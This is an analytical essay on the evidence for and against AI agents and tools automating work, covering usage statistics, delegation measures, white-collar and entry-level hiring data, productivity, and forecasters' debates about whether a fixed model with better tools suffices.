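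Download figures don't show how often people use a tool, however, because someone may install it and never run it, or install it once and run it every day. Stein had download figures for only about a fifth of the servers, the packages in which these tools come. The calculation also treats one installation of a server as one use of every tool in it. If a calendar server has three tools for reading appointments and one for adding them, each installation counts as three-quarters reading, even if its owner only adds appointments. The figures also leave out many ready-made connections in products such as Claude and ChatGPT. Stein warns that the download figures may mostly show what developers are trying out.

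The software share depends a good deal on whose activity the data record. Stein compares the downloads with published figures for several AI products:

| Data | Computer and mathematical work | Office and administrative work |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Bing Copilot, 2024 | 6.5% | 13.1% |
| Comet, Perplexity's browser agent, 2025 | 30.4% | 5.0% |
| Claude.ai, November 2025 | 36.0% | 8.3% |
| ChatGPT, 2024–2025 | 36.6% | 7.9% |
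| Claude through its programming interface, November 2025 | 51.7% | 15.1% |
| Downloads of agent tools, 2024–2026 | 92.0% | 1.1% |

The studies used different methods to assign activity to occupations, so small differences mean little. But less than a third of Comet's use was for computer work, even though Comet, like many of the downloaded tools, can act on websites. This suggests that the very high share of computer work among downloads partly reflects who installs such tools by hand. A browser tool may also count as software even when an agent uses it to fill in expense claims, because download data don't show how the tool was used.

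Still, computer and mathematical occupations employ only about 1.8% of the world's workers, and such work made up at least sixteen times that share of the use of every product except Bing Copilot. When these data were collected, agents had spread much further in programming than in most other work.

### How much people delegate

Anthropic's Economic Index uses software to classify samples of Claude conversations without people reading them. The June 2026 edition sorted conversations by their main output (Anthropic, 2026). In the chat app and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, 17% of conversations mainly produced an explanation, 15% a document or report, and 11% guidance. Documents and reports were the most common output of work conversations, at 20%. Personal use made up about 35% of conversations on weekdays and nearly 50% at weekends, so counting all conversations overstates how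 much paid work AI is doing.

The index also rates how much Claude decided for itself, on a scale from 1 to 5. Sessions in Claude Code scored 0.37 points higher on average than those in chat and Cowork. About two-thirds of the difference came from people handing over more of the work on the same kind of task. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 exchanges, while the median Claude Code session for the same purpose had one human prompt.

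The difference could have come from the models, because 54% of Claude Code sessions used Opus, Anthropic's more capable line, compared with 10% of other sessions. Anthropic therefore compared sessions that used the same model, and among those using Sonnet, Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher. This is one of the few field comparisons of different products running the same model, and it suggests that the product affects how much people delegate. However, people choose the product themselves, and someone who wants to hand over a whole job is more likely to open Claude Code. The rating also measures how much Claude decided, so a session can score highly even if the result was poor.

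Most people were still closely involved in the work. According to PPC Land, the previous edition classed 53% of Claude.ai conversations in February 2026 as collaborative, almost unchanged from 52% three months earlier. In the June data, conversations about tasks from the best-paid third of occupations had 1.53 times as many turns as those from the worst-paid third, so people stayed involved when the work was more valuable. Companies that build agents have also been cautious. In a survey Stein cites, 68% of those deploying agents typically allowed at most ten steps before a person intervened.

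Use also lags behind what the models could do. In March 2026, Anthropic estimated that language models could speed up 94% of computer and mathematical tasks but found only 33% affected in practice, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new study shows AI is nowhere near its theoretical job disruption*. The 33% figure covers only Claude use, so it excludes work that people do with other companies' models. A task can also count as affected when AI does only a small part of it.

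Usage records have no comparison group, so they can't show whether people got more done. Anthropic surveyed about 9,700 regular users, and 86% said AI made them faster. The respondents had chosen to keep using Claude, and about 30% worked in computer and mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of US employees.

### The missing white-collar jobs

If AI were replacing many workers, employment should eventually fall in the jobs it does best. In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and the group RAISE US estimated how far this had gone (reported in Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). They estimated that the United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added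 4.4 million jobs. The report found that the shortfall came mostly from reduced hiring rather than layoffs.

About 700,000 jobs disappeared, while the 1.5 million shortfall is measured against the old trend, which would have put employment at about 33.4 million. If employment without AI would have been 1% below that trend, the shortfall would be 1.2 million, about a fifth less.

The timing also makes it unlikely that AI caused the whole decline. In April 2023, GPT-4 was a month old, and few companies had agents that could take over a job. Interest rates had been rising for a year, making companies less willing to expand, and many had hired far more people during the pandemic than they needed. The report mentions both explanations. A national total can't separate their effects from AI's, because all three would reduce hiring in the same industries at about the same time.

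Companies' own reports are consistent with an effect on hiring. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude, and they described few layoffs but less hiring. They also said that the most valuable uses often required reorganising jobs around AI, which takes time and could delay its effect on employment. All the companies were Anthropic's customers, and managers can't be sure how many people their companies would have hired without AI.

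### Evidence on young workers

Beginners should feel such an effect first, because companies often give them the routine work that agents do well. At Anthropic, the share of junior employees among new technical hires fell from 27% to 9%, and about a third of machine-learning managers said they were hiring less because of AI. Irwin and Brown report that in the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job advertisements across the country was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in industries that use AI widely. It had hardly changed in the economy as a whole.

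That comparison makes a general slowdown a less likely explanation, since it would have affected other industries too. But the average includes the hiring boom of 2021 and 2022. If the industries that now use AI most had also hired the most beginners during the boom, their share would have fallen anyway.

Anthropic's March study found no systematic rise in unemployment among workers in the most exposed occupations since the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, but hiring of people aged 22 to 25 into those occupations had fallen by about 14% (Hisokawa, 2026, *Anthropic Study Finds No AI Job Losses Yet*). Hiring can fall without raising measured unemployment in an occupation because official statistics assign unemployed people to the occupation of their last job. A graduate who never found a first job as a programmer is therefore not counted as an unemployed programmer. Other young people may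 have taken a different kind of job or stayed at university.

Economists can rule out some other explanations for a fall in employment by comparing jobs in the same company over the same period. Lower sales or higher borrowing costs affect the whole company, so they should not reduce only the jobs that AI can do. In US data, employment of young workers in those jobs still declines in this comparison. The decline is in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment has grown in occupations where they use it most as an assistant.

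This is the strongest evidence that AI has affected young workers, but it isn't conclusive. When borrowing costs rise, a company may cancel new software projects before it cuts its sales team, and the resulting loss of software jobs would look like an effect of AI. Employment records also don't show which model or tools a company used, so they can't be used to determine whether a stronger model or a better harness caused a change in employment.

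### Output per hour

A large gain from AI should eventually appear in productivity, or output per hour of work. A very large gain across the economy could show up in national figures, but a large gain in a few occupations might not. Computer and mathematical jobs make up about 4% of US employment. If everyone in them could do the same work in half the time, total hours would fall by about 2% and output per hour would rise by about 2%. Spread over two years, that increase would add one percentage point a year to productivity growth, which ordinary changes in investment and demand could easily hide.

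## The arguments for and against broad automation

National statistics may take years to show how far AI will change work, so earlier forecasts have to rely on partial evidence. Arguments from such evidence are weaker than experiments, because people who know the same facts can reach very different forecasts. In November 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, who has written for Epoch AI, agreed on a good deal in a discussion about the future of AI. But Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Kokotajlo expects superintelligence (AI more capable than any human expert) in 2027, while Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

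Confident forecasts have both overestimated and underestimated AI. About ten years ago, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted that radiologists would be practically extinct within five years. Their numbers have grown, as the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan pointed out in a July 2026 talk, *What will be left for us to work on?* In 2021, forecasters expected slow progress on MATH, a set of school competition problems, but the best score rose from about 5% to 50% within a year, according to *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024).

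### An inference with four premises

The argument that tools, retrieval and harnesses will bring broad automation without a new base model needs four premises:

1. The gains around a fixed model are large.
2. They extend to most of the tasks that people do for pay.
3. They will continue.
4. What they supply is what keeps models from doing whole jobs.

Someone who gave each premise an independent 80% chance would be only 41% sure that all four hold (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41).

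Few people defend all four for a model whose weights never change. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, came close on the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). He said we should expect AI to automate white-collar tasks within five years even if AI progress stalls completely, because the tasks are so valuable and data about them is so easy to collect. But developers would use that data to train models on each kind of work, so his claim doesn't assume fixed weights.

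In Mounk's *Luis Garicano on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, the economist Luis Garicano makes the narrower claim that existing AI could automate many office tasks even if it stopped improving tomorrow. That supports the first two premises, but a job usually contains many tasks, and some may be much harder to automate than others.

### Unhobbling

Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument that large gains are possible without a new base model. He wrote that, until recently, models had to solve hard mathematics problems like a person who must answer with the first thing that comes to mind. Prompting them to reason step by step let them use abilities they already had, and he called removing such handicaps "unhobbling". His other examples included tools, harnesses, longer context windows and better post-training.

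On one set of agent tasks from METR, GPT-4's base model succeeded 5% of the time. Post-training raised that to 20% in the version OpenAI released, and better post-training, tools and an agent harness later raised it to nearly 40%. These are large gains from one base model, but 15 of the roughly 35 points came from the first round of post-training. The rest came from further training and software together, so this result doesn't show how much software alone would have added.

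Aschenbrenner thought that three things still separated a chatbot from a colleague: knowledge of the company, the ability to use a computer, and time to think. He made the last point with numbers. By his estimate, GPT-4 could think coherently for only a few hundred tokens, which he compared to a few minutes of human thought. A model that could use millions would have about 10,000 times as much thinking to draw on. In the board game Hex, an earlier study had found that about 16 times more computation during play was worth 10 times more training compute. At that rate, 10,000 times more thinking would be worth

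10^(4 / 1.2) ≈ 2,000

times more training compute. Aschenbrenner put it at roughly 1,000, about the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. If this held for office work, a fixed model could improve enormously. But Hex has exact rules and a clear winner, so a program can tell which of its ideas are good. A model writing a business plan has no such check.

Most of the limitations he listed have since shrunk. Current models reason before they answer, operate computers and work alone for hours, and harnesses give them a rough form of long-term memory. He was right that these changes would turn chatbots into agents. However, models learned to reason before answering mainly through reinforcement learning, and developers also trained them to use computers.

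He predicted that by 2027 the result would look like a "drop-in remote worker", an agent that joins a company, learns how it operates and completes projects lasting weeks. The deadline is still a year away. In mid-2026, the best agent on the Remote Labor Index completed about one freelance project in six.

Aschenbrenner thought an AI remote worker would probably need a somewhat better base model than GPT-4 as well as better software. His forecast for 2027 assumed about 100,000 times more effective compute (training compute multiplied by improvements in algorithms). Nobody has turned GPT-4 into such a worker by adding tools.

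### Whether the gains reach most tasks

Tools add almost nothing to scores on research mathematics but account for the whole score on tasks that consist of operating a computer. The average gain across benchmarks is therefore a poor guide to most paid work.

In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, written for Epoch AI, Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that even research depends mostly on abilities other than reasoning. Researchers also have to pursue goals independently, work with images and other media, and stay coherent through long projects. An AI that could do all of this could do most other jobs too, so they expect most of its value to come from use throughout the economy. This is a strong argument that sufficiently capable AI would lead to broad automation. It doesn't show that better tools could give an existing model the missing abilities, which may have to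 come from training.

Such training is easier for some kinds of work than for others. Software can check the results of both coding and computer use, but AI improved more slowly at using computers. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that this is because a developer can let a thousand agents practise on identical copies of a program, while Amazon would detect and block a thousand agents sent to shop on its site. Developers can build imitation websites, but that takes a great deal of labour.

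A related objection is that AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take decades to collect. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that data shortages would slow automation but not stop it.

Narayanan doubts the second premise for a different reason. His team measured reliability by testing whether agents behave consistently, cope with small changes, recognise their own failures and avoid irreversible damage. Over about two years of new models, accuracy rose steeply, but reliability improved by only 5 to 10 percentage points. He says an agent can currently have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, working without supervision and handling high-stakes tasks. A harness can help by requiring a person to approve risky actions, but the agent is then no longer working without supervision.

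### Whether the gains will continue

Many harness features lose their value once developers train the same behaviour into the model, although looking up current facts should stay useful. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long argued that neural networks need to work with symbolic software (programs that follow explicit rules), which would give tools a lasting role. In 2025 he said the gains that models such as OpenAI's o3 got from running code supported this view and proved that making models larger is not enough.

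The experiments with Python partly support Marcus's reading, since the tool let a Qwen model beat a much larger one, but only after it was trained to use Python. Claude Opus 5's olympiad results without tools, however, show that some work that once seemed to need outside software no longer does. Marcus's reading is a good objection to relying on size alone, but it doesn't support the idea that tools can replace better models, because he argues that the models have a weakness that needs repair.

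### Learning on the job

Patel's main objection is to the fourth premise. In his June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he argues that people are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their failures and improve with practice. He compares current models to saxophone students who each try once, make a mistake and leave. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the notes before trying to play. Patel argues that nobody would learn the saxophone this way, however good the notes became.

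Retrieval, skills and memory files are all notes in this sense. Patel found that Claude Code sometimes undid an improvement the two of them had worked out together, because the summary made during compaction had left out the reason for it. He estimated that if AI progress stopped, less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear. Bricken, also assuming that progress stopped, expected white-collar tasks in general to be automated. They disagree largely about whether a model trained on many separate tasks can do a whole job.

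Patel gives a later example of why he thinks it does not in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. A biologist has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher replied that training a model to do this would be easy. Patel agrees that it could be done, but says that the next laboratory prepares its slides differently and that every worker faces many such small judgements each day, so building a training program for each would not be worthwhile.

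A defender of notes can reply that a long enough context window would make learning unnecessary. Patel puts the point fairly himself: if employees become useful after six months, a model could keep those six months in its context. At Aschenbrenner's rate of 100 tokens a minute, 26 working weeks of 40 hours come to

100 × 60 × 40 × 26 = 6.24 million tokens

or about six times a window of a million tokens. That counts only the worker's thoughts, not the documents, screens and conversations. The length is not absurdly far off, but the model would still have to draw the right lesson from all that text. *When Memories Get Good* predicts that ordinary notes will become quite useful during 2026 and 2027, partly because newer models are better at ignoring notes that don't apply. In that case the notes improve because the model does.

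Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to Patel that models learn differently from people only in degree. He said models need more examples and are worse at judging their own work, but both weaknesses are shrinking. He also thought that something other than learning, such as poor performance as an agent, limits AI on most useful tasks. His reply weakens Patel's explanation but doesn't show that a fixed model is enough for broad automation. Like Patel, Greenblatt doubted that AI would automate white-collar work on a massive scale without further progress.

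Some researchers expected AI models to gain basic learning abilities soon. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. In late November 2026, Patel still cited the lack of these abilities as a limit on what models can do at work. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, he says that people who expect GPT-6 to automate all white-collar work have a naive idea of what a job involves.

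His timeline has nevertheless become much shorter. In June 2025, he gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032. He now expects superintelligence by 2030, because he thinks AI will help build better AI. Someone can therefore believe broad automation is close and still reject the idea that today's models need only better software.

### Slow adoption and human responsibility

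Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor, two of the researchers behind the HAL leaderboard, think the main obstacles lie outside the model. They call AI a "normal technology", meaning one that could matter as much as electricity but would take decades to change the economy. Factory owners gained little when they first replaced steam engines with electric power. The large gains came after some 40 years, when owners had rearranged their machines, retrained their workers and changed how they organised production.

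Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, use software engineering as their test case because agents are good at it and few regulations stand in the way. They divide the work into deciding what to build, building it, and delivering something that people can answer for. AI has mostly sped up the second part. They cite a study of 100,000 developers in which agents increased lines of code eightfold but software releases by only 30%. A 30% increase is roughly what we would expect if writing code had been a quarter of the work and became almost instant (1 / 0.75 = 1.33). The comparison is imperfect, since each release may now contain more.

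Patel dismisses slow adoption as an explanation, calling it "cope". Borrowing an argument from the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, he points out that skilled immigrants fit into the economy quickly. An AI with the same abilities should be even easier to employ, because it could read a company's files in minutes and the company could make copies of an AI that worked well. On Patel's view, a model that learns on the job would spread rapidly, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor's view implies that companies would still need years to reorganise. Nobody has such a model yet, so neither prediction has been decisively tested.

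AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* gives another reply, predicting that within 2 to 10 years AI will begin to improve itself and that the resulting systems will make today's judgements about what AI can't do irrelevant. In his July talk, Narayanan took this possibility seriously but denied that any laboratory breakthrough would suddenly end people's jobs. A new medicine, for example, would still need clinical trials, which often take 10 to 15 years. This is a good answer for medicine but less convincing for bookkeeping or advertising, where a company can change its software without waiting for a trial.

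Narayanan also concedes that the economic potential is already there, and that people could realise it over a couple of decades even if models stopped improving. They would have to make agents more reliable, connect them to existing systems, record unwritten knowledge and change some regulations. He expects this to transform jobs rather than eliminate most of them, with people staying in charge.

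That last expectation depends partly on a political choice. Narayanan and Kapoor want laws and professional norms to keep people accountable for what AI produces. But accountability does not determine how many people are needed. If checking became faster, one engineer might answer for work that now takes five.

### How the same tool can shrink one job and expand another

AI can automate a task without automating the whole job, and many jobs without automating most of the economy. US statistics illustrate the first point because they have long counted programmers, who mainly write code to other people's specifications, separately from software engineers, who also decide what to build and take responsibility for it. Programming jobs have declined for years, while software engineering jobs have grown.

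A simple formula shows how this can happen. If AI makes a share s of a job k times as fast, output per worker rises by a factor of

1 / ((1 − s) + s / k)

Suppose AI makes coding ten times as fast. Narayanan estimates that coding is perhaps a third of a software engineer's work, and we can assume it is 90% of a programmer's. Suppose also that software becomes cheaper and customers want 60% more of it.

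| | Software engineer | Programmer |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the job that AI speeds up | 33% | 90% |
| Output per worker | 1.43 times | 5.26 times |
| Change in number of jobs | +12% | −70% |

The tool and the growth in demand are the same for both occupations, but the engineer's expands and the programmer's loses most of its jobs. This would change if AI also learned to do most of the deciding and checking, and the engineer's column would then look like the programmer's. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people would move on to harder decisions as software became more complex. This has happened before, but past tools could not take over decisions, so history is a limited guide.

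Software engineering has survived as an occupation so far. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study by Federal Reserve economists, who found that employment of US software engineers was still growing, but about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than they would have expected without AI. The study leaves out self-employment, so the gap may partly reflect engineers who started businesses.

Complete automation of an occupation is rare. Of the 270 occupations in the 1950 US census, only the elevator operator disappeared through automation. Others, such as the telegraph operator, disappeared because people stopped wanting the service. AI can also reduce demand for a service, as when students use a chatbot instead of paying a homework-help company.

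Automating most of the economy would take much more than automating most office tasks, since many people work in construction, repair, transport or care. Garicano also expects slow steps to limit growth even where AI is excellent. If AI designed a hundred times as many cancer drugs, hospitals could still test only a limited number of them.

### Tools alone, or tools with better models

The claim that tools will automate most work with today's models is much stronger than the claim that tools and better models will do so together. To test the stronger claim, a company would have to keep one model for several years while improving everything around it, then see how many whole jobs the agents could do. No company is likely to try, because developers release better models every few months.

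Most forecasters defend the weaker claim and disagree mainly about timing. In their November discussion, Kokotajlo and Erdil estimated the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that would produce AI more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo put it at over 50% and Erdil at about 20%. Erdil expects that AI in 2027 will be able to beat any game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Such robots would extend automation to simple physical tasks, but this would require training new models, not just giving existing ones more tools.
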